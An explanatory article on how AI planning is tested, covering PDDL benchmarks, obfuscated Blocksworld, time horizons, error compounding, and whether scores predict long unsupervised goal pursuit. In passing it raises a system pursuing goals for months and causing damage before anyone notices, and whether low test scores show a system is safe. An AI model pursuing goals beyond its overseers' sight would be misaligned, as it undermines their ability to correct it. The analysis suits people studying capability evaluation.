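# Evaluating strategic multi-step planning in AI systems, and whether the scores predict real-world goal pursuit

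## What planning, strategy and goal pursuit mean in an evaluation

In artificial intelligence, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to one that meets a goal. Researchers worked on it for decades with special-purpose search programs called planners. In the last few years they have also tried large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT. A planning benchmark is a fixed set of planning problems with a scoring rule. Some benchmarks require only a written plan, while others measure how well the system runs a simulated business or operates a piece of software.

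Scores on some of these tests have risen quickly. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) gave several models 360 newly generated problems. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 245 of them, eleven more than the strongest conventional planner in the comparison. Such results are used to support the claim that a system that plans this well could also pursue a real-world goal for weeks or months with little supervision. Such a system could do a lot of useful work, but it could also do a lot of damage before anyone noticed. Whether the claim follows from the results depends partly on what its terms mean, because "planning", "strategic" and "long-horizon" each cover several abilities, and two tests with the same label may measure different ones.

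### A package for London

Corrêa and colleagues explain formal planning using the example of a truck that must take a package from Paris to London. Small changes to this example can show the differences between most of the relevant concepts.

In a simple planning problem, a truck and a package are both in Paris, and the package has to get to London. A state describes everything relevant to the problem at one moment. The truck can be in either city, and the package can be in either city or on the truck, so there are six states. An action turns one state into another and has preconditions. For example, the truck can load the package only if both are in the same city. The goal is a condition that only some states meet, here that the package is in London and off the truck. The shortest plan is to load the package, drive to London and unload it.

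*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) defines a planning task as ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩. S is the set of states, A the set of actions, s₀ the initial state and G the set of states that satisfy the goal. The function γ gives the state that results from taking an action in a given state, and is undefined if the action is impossible there. A sequence of actions is executable if each action is possible in the state where it is taken, and it is a valid plan if it also ends in G. Suppose a truck in Paris must deliver a package to London. "Drive, load, unload" is not executable, because the package is still in Paris when the truck reaches London. "Load, drive" is executable but leaves the package on the truck. A program can check both properties, so nobody has to judge whether an answer looks sensible. The usual score, coverage, is the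 number of tasks for which a system produces a valid plan.

Writing down the three steps is plan generation. The system reads a description, returns a list and never touches a truck.

In execution and replanning, the system carries out the delivery one action at a time. If the crossing at Calais closes while the truck is on its way, the system has to notice, drop the rest of its plan and find another port. Unlike plan generation, this requires actions that gather information. Checking the traffic report doesn't move the truck, but it may save the delivery. Execution can also fail when nothing unexpected happens. In the test that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues built, there were no surprises, and a system could always read the situation, write a full plan and then follow it. Even so, the best result was 78% of the solvable tasks when systems only had to write a plan, and 40% when they had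 to act. The models tested were older, though, and lacked the long reasoning training of current ones.

A rival carrier changes the problem again. Suppose the trip costs €300 and the customer takes the lower of two quotes. A quote of €500 earns €200 if the rival asks €550, and nothing if the rival asks €450. The best quote therefore depends on the rival's price, which facts about the roads don't determine. *VS-Bench* (2025), a test of models in multi-agent games, attributes the difficulty to the reward, which depends on the other participants' actions as well as one's own. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) defines strategic reasoning as choosing the best action by predicting and adapting to what others do. *Strat-Reasoner* (2026) even calls single-agent reasoning non-strategic.

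That usage is a little narrow for tests in which a model runs a simulated company. The outcome there may also depend on facts the model cannot see, such as a customer close to bankruptcy, or on effects that arrive months after the decision. Strategic planning, in the broader sense, is planning under any of these conditions. This definition doesn't depend on the number of steps, so a single sealed bid counts as strategic even though a thousand-step route through an empty road network does not.

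The length of the task matters when the truck has a year of deliveries to make. Customers pay sixty days late but the fuel supplier requires immediate payment, so a contract the firm accepts in January can bankrupt it in March even if every package arrives on time.

Finally, goal pursuit is whether the system keeps working toward the goal when the owner goes away and nobody checks, for example whether it still chases the unpaid invoice in October and still looks at the traffic report. This differs from skill. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. By that definition, a poor navigator that tries everything it can is more goal-directed than a brilliant one that stops looking at the map.

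In formal planning, the goal G is part of the input. The tester specifies it, the planner returns a sequence of actions, and the program ends. Saying that the system itself has a goal, by contrast, is a claim about how it behaves across many situations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) treats such claims as a useful abstraction for explaining and predicting behaviour, which does not require the system to want anything.

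### Steps, working hours and months

The length of the year of deliveries can be measured in steps, skilled-human working time or calendar time. Each round trip takes four steps (load, drive, unload, drive back), so one trip on each of 250 working days makes 1,000 steps. The job might take a good dispatcher two hours a day, or 500 hours in total. It lasts a year in calendar time, though a simulation of it may finish within hours.

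*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions it requires. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, instead uses the time a task takes a human. Its 50% time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

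This figure measures how difficult a task is, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which explicitly rejects the common reading that it is the length of time an AI system can work alone. The paper adds that AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A system with a two-hour time horizon may therefore run for only twenty minutes, and the figure does not by itself show what happens if the system runs for a month.

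Repeating a task doesn't make it longer in METR's sense. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up. By the same reasoning, 250 unconnected deliveries are one short task, repeated. Late payment connects the year's deliveries, because each decision then limits the later ones.

Even a single connected task can take a long time without having many steps. The forum post *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* distinguishes tasks that take people a long time because the way through is hard to see from those that simply have many steps, each with some chance of a fatal mistake. If a system gets each of 1,000 steps right with probability 99.9%, and no mistake is recoverable, it finishes about 37% of the time (0.999 to the power of 1,000). Better reliability per step would fix this, but it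 would not help a system that cannot find a way through at all.

The meaning of a time horizon becomes uncertain at the long end of the scale. Writing for METR (2026), one of the main developers of the time-horizon method points out that all of the tasks are self-contained, whereas most months-long human work involves collaboration. The tasks include no extended exchange with a human, so the developer sees no right answer to whether a three-year time horizon would mean three years of work with a manager's usual feedback or with none. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's acknowledgement that none of the original tasks involves interaction with other autonomous agents, so even the long ones are not strategic in the narrow sense.

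Horizon is often confused with context length and memory. Context length is the amount of text a model can take in at once, and memory is whether information from one step or session is still available at a later one. Chen and colleagues argue that the three are logically independent, and the haulage firm illustrates this. A model with a short context can complete the year if another program keeps summarising the accounts for it. A model with a very long context may still retain nothing from the previous day. A system that stores which customers want deliveries before nine has memory, even if none of its tasks is longer than one trip.

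### Model, agent and harness

That "other program" is part of what evaluators call the harness, or scaffold. A language model on its own only produces text, so if it writes "drive to Calais", the harness has to pass the instruction to the truck. The harness also returns the result to the model, stores notes, retries after errors and prompts the model for the next action. Chen and colleagues use "agent" for the model together with the prompting that turns its output into actions, and keep the harness separate. Others use the word more loosely to include the harness. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues add the useful restriction that a system counts as an agent only if it acts on an environment, by sensing it or changing it. A model that only writes out a plan does not qualify.

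According to Chen and colleagues, the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness, and the harness often limits task length. A score on a long task therefore reflects both the model and the harness, and it can change when only the harness does. Corrêa and colleagues avoided most of this problem by giving the models no tools, but tests of execution cannot do that.

### From a high score to a capacity

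With these terms in place, the inference from a planning score to long pursuit of a goal in the world needs four premises:

1. The score reflects planning ability, and does not come from familiarity with the test or from help that the harness gave.
2. A system that can produce a plan can carry it out over many steps.
3. What the system does under test conditions it can also do in the world.
4. The system will apply its ability to a goal and keep to it.

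If all four premises hold, a high score indicates a capacity to pursue goals in the real world over long periods. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it were true, would have to give all four together only about a 40% chance. If any premise is false, the conclusion could still be true, but the score would be no reason to believe it.

Familiarity with the tasks is a concern even for good tests. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced every meaningful name in their tasks with random strings, a check called obfuscation, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 245 solved tasks to 231, but its reasoning showed that it often recognised the disguised puzzle in four of the eight families. The drop from 78% to 40% concerns execution. METR describes its own tasks as much "cleaner" than real economically valuable labour, and the commentator Naam, in *The Most Important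 Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads in-house data from OpenAI and Google as showing far shorter horizons on real research than forecasts from benchmarks imply. Everitt and colleagues, who studied how well models keep to a goal, found that most of those they tested in spring 2025 did not fully use their abilities.

The fourth premise differs from the others because it concerns what a system tends to do, while the conclusion is about what a system can do. An operator can supply some of the persistence from outside, with a harness that restarts the model each morning and puts the goal at the top of its prompt. The premise therefore matters most when a system runs with no one directing it, and less when a person is using it as a tool.

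### The chess engine

Chess engines are the hard case for this argument. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and engines on ordinary computers now play far better than any human. In the notation above, S contains the legal positions, A the legal moves and G the positions in which the opponent is in checkmate. An engine looks many moves ahead against an opponent who is trying to stop it, so its planning is strategic even in the narrow sense. Its rating reflects its skill at chess. It carries its plans through to the end of the game and plays the same way in a tournament as in a test, whether or not anyone is watching.

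On a narrow reading, then, all four premises are true of it, yet it pursues no goal outside the game. It cannot plan to keep its computer running, because no position describes the computer and no legal move affects its power supply.

The problem is what "world" and "goal" refer to. The engine's world is chess and its goal is mate, but the conclusion is about the world at large. To support that conclusion, the third premise has to cover situations the test did not represent, and the fourth has to cover goals other than the one the designer built in. Both premises are then much stronger than they first appear, and a planning score alone gives little support to either.

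It is less clear how much of this applies to language models. A high score on formal logistics puzzles is evidence of skill at those puzzles, as a chess rating is evidence of skill at chess. But a chess engine is confined to chess by its inputs and moves, and a language model has no such fixed boundary. A model that solves a logistics puzzle can also read a real invoice. Whether it can pay the invoice depends on the harness, which a developer can change in an afternoon. The chess engine therefore shows that excellent lookahead is not enough for real-world goal pursuit, but it gives no reason to think that language models lack whatever else is needed.

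### Low scores and safety

Inferring that a system is safe because it fails planning tests requires separate assumptions.

Treating a score as a measure of ability assumes that the test drew out what the system can do. METR tries to ensure this by choosing a harness on a small practice set, fixing spurious failures and checking that the model had a large enough text budget. The scoring rule also affects the result. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues end an attempt at the first impossible action, and they acknowledge that a rule that only reported the error would favour the acting systems. A second assumption is that the system used the ability it has, which Everitt and colleagues found many models failed to do. Conversely, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* warns that consistent failure may reflect limited capability and not an absence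 of goal-directed behaviour, so failure alone does not show which is missing.

The harm in question must also depend on the ability the test measures. A system that plans badly can still do damage if a person plans for it.

The score also has to stay low, but scores have risen with newer models. Of the 360 tasks Corrêa and colleagues set, GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205.

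## Testing whether a model can produce a valid plan

Tests of written plans are the easiest way to check the first premise, that a score reflects planning ability rather than familiarity with the test or help from the harness. In these tests, the model usually works without tools, and a program checks its answer.

### How a program checks a plan

Most of these tests use PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which splits a problem into two files. The domain file defines the types of object, the relations that can hold between them, and the possible actions. The task file lists the objects in one problem, the initial state and the goal. The same domain file can be used for any number of tasks.

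Blocksworld has become the standard domain for testing language models. A hand rearranges lettered blocks using four actions: pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block, and unstack it. As *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), a study of training models to correct their own reasoning, explains, the hand can hold only one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. PDDL expresses such rules as preconditions. Each action also has effects, the facts that it makes true or false. Unstacking block x from block y looks like this:

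```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y)
               (not (on ?x ?y)) (not (clear ?x)) (not (handempty))))
```

A block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it. Facts not listed in an action's effects don't change.

Suppose there are three blocks. C sits on A, B stands alone on the table, and the hand is empty. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six actions, and a validator goes through them in order:

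| Step | Action | Preconditions to check | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C is on A, C is clear, hand is empty | Hand holds C, A is clear |
| 2 | Put down C | Hand holds C | C is on the table, hand is empty |
| 3 | Pick up B | B is on the table and clear, hand is empty | Hand holds B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | Hand holds B, C is clear | B is on C, hand is empty |
| 5 | Pick up A | A is on the table and clear, hand is empty | Hand holds A |
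| 6 | Stack A on B | Hand holds A, B is clear | A is on B, B is on C: goal reached |

The best-known validator, VAL, can check plans of any length. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) describes a custom equivalent that parses each action, tests its preconditions against the current state, and tests whether the final state meets the goal. A plan must pass all three checks.

A tempting wrong plan starts by picking up B and stacking it on C. Both actions are legal and achieve half of the goal, but C is still on A, so A is at the bottom of a pile. The validator, VAL, rejects the plan at the third step, when the hand tries to pick up A, and reports which precondition failed. A plan that stops after step 4 of the table contains only legal actions, but it fails because A is still on the table at the end.

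Suppose a plan picks up B, puts it back, and then carries out the six actions in the table. The plan is valid, though it wastes two actions. It would pass a test of satisficing planning, which accepts any valid plan, but not one of optimal planning, which requires a shortest plan.

The choice between the two affects what a score measures. In Blocksworld, anyone can solve any task by putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up. This takes careful bookkeeping but hardly any lookahead. Corrêa and colleagues, who used satisficing planning, read the reasoning of Google's Gemini models and found that they often used this method. The bookkeeping is hard with hundreds of blocks, but a high score on these tasks is weaker evidence of lookahead than it first appears.

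### The claim that language models cannot plan

PlanBench, which Valmeekam and colleagues published in 2023, made tasks of this kind a standard test for language models. Its Blocksworld tasks are small, with at most five blocks and optimal plans of at most 16 actions. Even so, according to a summary by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, the models' plans in early tests often looked plausible but failed validation, and they failed more often when the testers renamed actions and objects.

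Mystery Blocksworld is the best-known version of Blocksworld with changed names. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) describes its vocabulary as non-specific or deceptive, and says the purpose is to test whether models rely on common-sense knowledge when they plan. The rules are the same as in ordinary Blocksworld, so a system that works from the rules alone should do equally well on both.

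These failures led Kambhampati and colleagues to argue in 2024 that language models can't plan, although they can help a planning system by proposing candidate plans for an external program to check. They saw the models as very good pattern matchers that produced fluent text without working through the problem. Two further findings supported this view. Asking a model to reason step by step helped in Blocksworld only when the prompts were narrow and problem-specific. Asking it to criticise its own plans made them worse, while criticism from a sound external validator improved them.

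In 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers. Valmeekam and colleagues tested it the same year and found a marked improvement, but o1 was still unreliable on larger tasks and obfuscated ones. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) compared nine models with Fast Downward, a widely used conventional planner, on 93 problems from five domains. The two best models, o1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking, each solved 63.4% of the problems, while Fast Downward solved all but two.

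Even the successes were hard to interpret, because the problems came from planning competitions held between 2000 and 2014 and had been online for years. Models without reasoning training did well in the elevator domain, so Goebel and Zips suspected that the domain was in the training data.

### A comparison with conventional planners

Corrêa and colleagues designed their 2026 test to make recall much less likely. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, following the competition's settings for size. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, and some plans have more than 1,000 steps. Each model received the two PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, and VAL checked every plan.

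The comparison included three conventional planners: LAMA, a common baseline in this research, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which won two tracks of the 2023 competition. Of the 360 tasks, LAMA solved 204, DecStar 227 and Scorpion Maidu 234. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, its predecessor Gemini 3 Pro solved 233, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, solved 157. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 45 in each domain, first with ordinary names and then with obfuscated ones, which make no difference to the planner.

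| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (rebuild towers) | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (serve sandwiches, some children have allergies) | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (robots paint a pattern) | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (run a lift) | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (planetary vehicles collect samples) | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
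| Sokoban (push boxes onto marked squares) | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collect tools, tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (deliver packages) | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| **All 360** | **234** | **205** | **152** | **245** | **231** |

These results refute the claim that language models can't plan, at least as it was made in 2023. GPT-5 produced one valid Miconic plan with 1,729 steps, and pattern matching on fluent text doesn't produce a valid plan of several hundred steps for a task nobody had seen before.

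It is much less clear whether the best model is now better than the best planners. The planners still lead in Miconic, Rovers, Sokoban and, narrowly, Transport. The gap is wide in Rovers, where LAMA solved 34 tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16. The models did best in Childsnack and Spanner, where a good plan repeats the same pattern of actions many times. Without those two domains, Gemini's total is 156, behind DecStar's 158, LAMA's 171 and Scorpion Maidu's 181. Finishing two tasks behind DecStar, a competition winner, is still a good result, but Gemini's overall win depends on which domains the competition included.

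The margin of eleven tasks is also small, given only one attempt per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks with obfuscated names than with ordinary ones. Random strings seem unlikely to make deliveries easier to plan, so chance can probably shift a domain's count by several tasks.

The planners need far less computing power than the language models. Each planner ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory and a 30-minute limit, and typically needed only seconds for a task it could solve. DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory just to run. Corrêa and colleagues say the difference in energy use is orders of magnitude. They also note that planners keep a decisive advantage in optimal planning, which their study did not test. A company that already has its problem in PDDL has little reason to use a language model to solve it. Resource use matters less,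 though, for judging what the models can do.

### What obfuscation tests

Names like "drive", "truck" and "city" give a model a lot of information about a task before it processes the rules. Obfuscation removes this information by replacing the names with random strings. If a model's score depended on associations between familiar words, the score should drop sharply.

Removing the meaning of the words in the tasks lowered the scores of the older models that Corrêa and colleagues tested. GPT-4.1 went from 20 solved tasks to none. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 157 to 93, a loss of 41%, and GPT-5 lost 26%. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6%, so its planning depends very little on what the words mean.

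The extra difficulty also makes models reason for longer. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning on obfuscated tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), the mid-sized model QwQ-32B typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a Mystery Blocksworld puzzle, far more than for the plain version. A low score can therefore result from a limit on output. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* also includes Mystery Blocksworld but allows 2,048 output tokens, about a tenth of what QwQ-32B used. A model that needs as much reasoning as QwQ-32B would be cut off before it answered.

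The weakness of obfuscation is that Gemini still consistently recognised four of the eight domains (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport), though it never recognised the other four. For example, it identified Sokoban from random strings that described objects moving on a grid, and could then use whatever it had learned about Sokoban in training.

Gemini's total fell by seven tasks both in the four domains it recognised (from 104 to 97) and in the four it never identified (from 141 to 134). The proportional loss was slightly larger in the recognised domains. If recognition accounted for the score, the loss there should have been smaller. Corrêa and colleagues also conclude that recall of known domains doesn't fully explain the result.

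This isn't conclusive, because a model can use something it has learned without mentioning it in its reasoning. All eight domains are public, and people have written for years about how to solve them. New tasks prevent a model from recalling answers, but it can still recall methods. A model that has learned a good method for Sokoban can solve new Sokoban puzzles, but may fail in a domain with unfamiliar rules.

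Testing on domains absent from models' training data would separate planning ability from familiarity. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues wrote two such domains, one about assigning internet traffic to servers and one about placing hospital patients in suitable beds. They found that these were not systematically harder for models than the classical domains. This is weak evidence that models don't depend on familiarity with the classical domains, but the study tested only older models.

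### Where the findings conflict

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues reached a largely negative conclusion in the same year that Corrêa and colleagues reached a positive one. In the Miro-Lopez-Feliu test of written plans, 46% to 64% of the plans, depending on the prompting method, included an action that was impossible at that point in the plan. The tasks were far easier than the competition tasks, and the shortest plan for each had between 2 and 63 actions.

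The choice of models explains most of this. The researchers wanted to know whether elaborate prompting methods give models without reasoning training the ability to plan, so they deliberately used four such models, the strongest being OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024. The prompting methods mostly failed to do so. Average success ranged from 17% to 61% across models but only from 28% to 48% across prompting methods, and with only 40 solvable tasks, none of the gains from prompting was statistically significant after correction. These findings fit the GPT-4.1 result well but have little bearing on GPT-5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

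A conflicting result on the 8-puzzle is harder to explain. Eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three grid until they are in order, and no starting position needs more than 31 moves. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) tested four models without tools on 50 random puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking solved 30% with the best of three prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle and failed the others mostly by making illegal moves. The same model solved 161 of the 360 competition tasks, so its age can't explain the conflict.

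Part of the difference must come from the puzzle itself. Any move in the 8-puzzle may disturb a tile that is already in place, and there is no equivalent of putting all the blocks on the table first, as a solver can in Blocksworld. Sokoban, the competition domain most like the 8-puzzle, was also among the models' worst. The answer format may matter too, though nobody has tested this. A PDDL plan for moving objects around a grid usually names the squares involved, so writing it out helps the model keep track of the position. Schepanowski and Ling asked only for the numbers of the tiles in the order they should move.

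In a second experiment, Schepanowski and Ling gave the models a list of the legal moves at every turn and asked them to choose one. No model solved any puzzle within 50 moves. They conclude that the models are weak at judging which moves bring the goal closer, even when they don't have to track the board. But the models also had to decide afresh each turn, with only the previous move and no plan to continue, and a person who forgot their plan after every move would probably keep returning to the same positions too.

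Results on PlanBench itself now conflict just as sharply. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of Mystery Blocksworld tasks unaided, while GPT-5.4 solved only 33%. Across four PlanBench domains, GPT-5.4 averaged about 28% and the smaller, older GPT-5-mini averaged 77%. GPT-5.4 is unlikely to be so much worse at planning than GPT-5-mini, so something in the set-up probably caused the gap, perhaps the amount of reasoning GPT-5.4 does by default. A reader who saw only the 33% could mistake it for proof that obfuscation still defeats the best models.

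### Tasks that have no solution

Some goals are impossible. In the three-block example, adding "C on A" to the goal would require each block to sit on another in a circle. A good planner can prove that no plan exists, and an assistant should at least recognize this. Coverage doesn't measure whether a system recognizes impossible goals, because it counts only the valid plans the system finds.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues included ten unsolvable tasks, one of them a circular tower. The models declared these tasks unsolvable in 32 of 360 attempts, or 9%. Of the 22 correct declarations in the part of the test that asked for written plans, 13 were for a single task in which neither of a robot's grippers could ever pick anything up. On solvable tasks, the models claimed that no plan existed in only one of 1,440 attempts.

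Newer models did better in a larger test. For *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 4,209 cases in which a model has to plan how to use software tools to meet a request given in text, images or video. They made 400 of the cases unsolvable in one of four ways. GPT-5 refused 80% of the cases with contradictory requirements, 75% of those missing a necessary tool, 89% of those missing an image, and 40% of those missing information. Other strong models were more uneven. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, refused 72% of the cases with contradictory requirements but only 16% of those missing a tool.

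Newer models are only part of the explanation, since GPT-4o appears in both studies. It refused 78% of contradictory requests in the Sun and colleagues test, yet recognised only 8 of 60 unsolvable tasks when Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues asked it for written plans. The two studies used different kinds of impossible task. A contradiction between two stated requirements is visible in the request. To discover that a delivery is impossible because the destination city has no truck, a model has to work through the consequences of the rules, which is much closer to planning. How often current reasoning models would notice the second kind is an open question.

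### Wrong answer keys and unreliable judges

A validator needs a formal model of the task. Many planning benchmarks use ordinary language and don't have one, so they grade plans against a correct answer written in advance or use another language model as the judge. Both methods have produced misleading scores.

Natural Plan, a 2024 benchmark of everyday planning, covers trips, meetings and calendars, and compares answers with a key. *NATURAL PLAN* (2024) reports adding constraints to the trip tasks until only one itinerary was possible, which makes scoring straightforward. La Malfa and colleagues checked the keys by hand and found two faults. Some calendar tasks have several valid answers, but the key accepts only one. The trip key also counts a day of travel as a day in both cities.

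Suppose a traveller has ten days for three cities and wants to spend four days in each. The trip takes two flights, and if each travel day counts toward both the departure and arrival cities, the stays add up to twelve days and the trip fits. A model that counts travel days only toward the departure city has just ten days to allocate, so no itinerary works. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted this second way. GPT-5.4 scored 5% on the trip tasks and Gemini 3 Flash scored 98%. If GPT-5.4 counts days as its predecessors did, most of that gap may come from a difference in how the models count days.

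A language model used as a judge can score the same answers differently each time. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score the same set of GPT-5.4's answers three times. The success rate varied by 6.8 percentage points on average across seven kinds of task, and by 12 points on meeting planning. It varied by 10 points even on PlanBench's logistics tasks, where the correct verdict is a matter of fact. They also note that a judge that can't solve a task may not be able to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

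Sun and colleagues use a language-model judge throughout and say that their benchmark is not a PDDL benchmark. The judge rated GPT-5's full plan correct in 74.5% of cases and GPT-4o's in 19.5%. On a smaller set of tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from 77% to 55% when the testers added tools that looked relevant but weren't. Differences this large are unlikely to be noise in the judging.

They also checked their scores against two tests in which a model carries out its plan. A second model criticised each plan using the benchmark's list of error types, and the first model revised it. On one of the tests, the share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's plans judged correct rose from 43% to 84%, but its average reward for carrying them out rose only from 0.62 to 0.69. Something other than the quality of the plans may have limited execution. The revisions may also have improved the plans' scores more than their quality,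 since the criticism and the scoring used the same error types.

### How far a formal score reflects planning ability

Most of the first premise holds for the best formal tests. The competition-based test gave the models no tools and no second attempts, so the harness can't have done the planning. VAL rules out lenient marking, the new tasks make recalled answers very unlikely, and the obfuscated versions show that the strongest model doesn't depend on familiar words.

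The results may still not generalize to other domains, because all eight domains were public before the models were trained, and a model's ability in one poorly predicts its ability in another. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, solved every Spanner task but only about a third of the Rovers tasks. A high total score therefore supports the claim that a model can write long, valid plans in some familiar domains, once someone else has listed every object, rule and action. It is only weak evidence that the model can plan in general. Testing current reasoning models in domains written after their training, with some unsolvable tasks included, would give better evidence. The server and hospital tasks would have been suitable, but they are now public, so the next test will need new ones.

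## Testing whether a model carries a plan through

A system carrying out GPT-5's 1,729-step lift plan would have to get every step right, or notice and repair any that went wrong. The second premise is that a system that can write such a plan can also carry it out.

### How errors compound

Suppose a system gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. It then completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the horizon H, counted in steps, at which the chance of success falls to a chosen rate s:

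H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising a model's per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% barely changes its score on a single-step test, but it makes the tasks the model can finish ten times as long. The "illusion" in the paper's title is that progress can look slow on short tests while the length of task a model can finish is growing quickly.

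The formula assumes that the chance of an error is the same at every step and doesn't depend on earlier steps, and that the system never recovers from a mistake. Neither assumption holds in general, and the horizon can change a lot when they fail.

A model that can recover from its mistakes can complete longer plans, even if it makes mistakes just as often. If every wrong turn ends the trip, a truck driver who takes a wrong turn at one junction in 100 has even odds of getting through 69 junctions. If the driver notices nine times out of ten and turns back, only one junction in 1,000 ends the trip, and the driver has even odds of getting through 693. But the driver has to notice the mistake, which is harder when there is no equivalent of a road sign, as with a wrong figure in the accounts. Chen and colleagues report in their survey that self-correction doesn't reliably improve a model's reasoning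 unless something outside the model shows it the error. Some mistakes also can't be undone, such as signing a contract.

One mistake can also make later mistakes more likely. A driver who doesn't notice a wrong turn, for example, will misread later signs because they think they're on a different road. When errors compound like this, the error rate rises after the first one, so a system that looked reliable over ten steps may be much less reliable over 100.

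### Execution with the plan supplied

Failure on a long task usually doesn't show whether the plan or its execution was at fault. Sinha and colleagues separated the two by giving the model the plan. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "grape" is −30, the total should be 12 after "apple" and −18 after "grape". The sequence of words is the plan, so the model only has to work out the next sum.

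The first experiments used models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, which had to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, saw its chance of having made no errors fall below 50% within 15 turns. By the formula, that corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95% per step, so accuracy must have fallen during the run.

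The growing transcript might have made the task harder, or the models might have been reacting to their own mistakes. To tell these explanations apart, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers in the transcript with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

Both explanations were partly right. With a fully correct history, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, while models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect. With errors in the history, the large models also became less accurate, and more errors caused a larger drop. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text, because a transcript full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

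The formula assumes strict scoring, in which a run fails at its first error, so self-conditioning doesn't affect the result. It does matter when work can survive an error, as it can in most real jobs. In those jobs, a system that gets worse after each mistake may turn one late delivery into a month of poor results.

With reasoning switched on, however, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Their reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers, which may be why the wrong answers did no harm. Ignoring earlier answers works for a running total because the model can add it up again from the words in the transcript. It would work less well for writing a program or managing a warehouse, where earlier mistakes change the code or stock the model has to work with.

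Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could do in one turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models managed no more than six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps.

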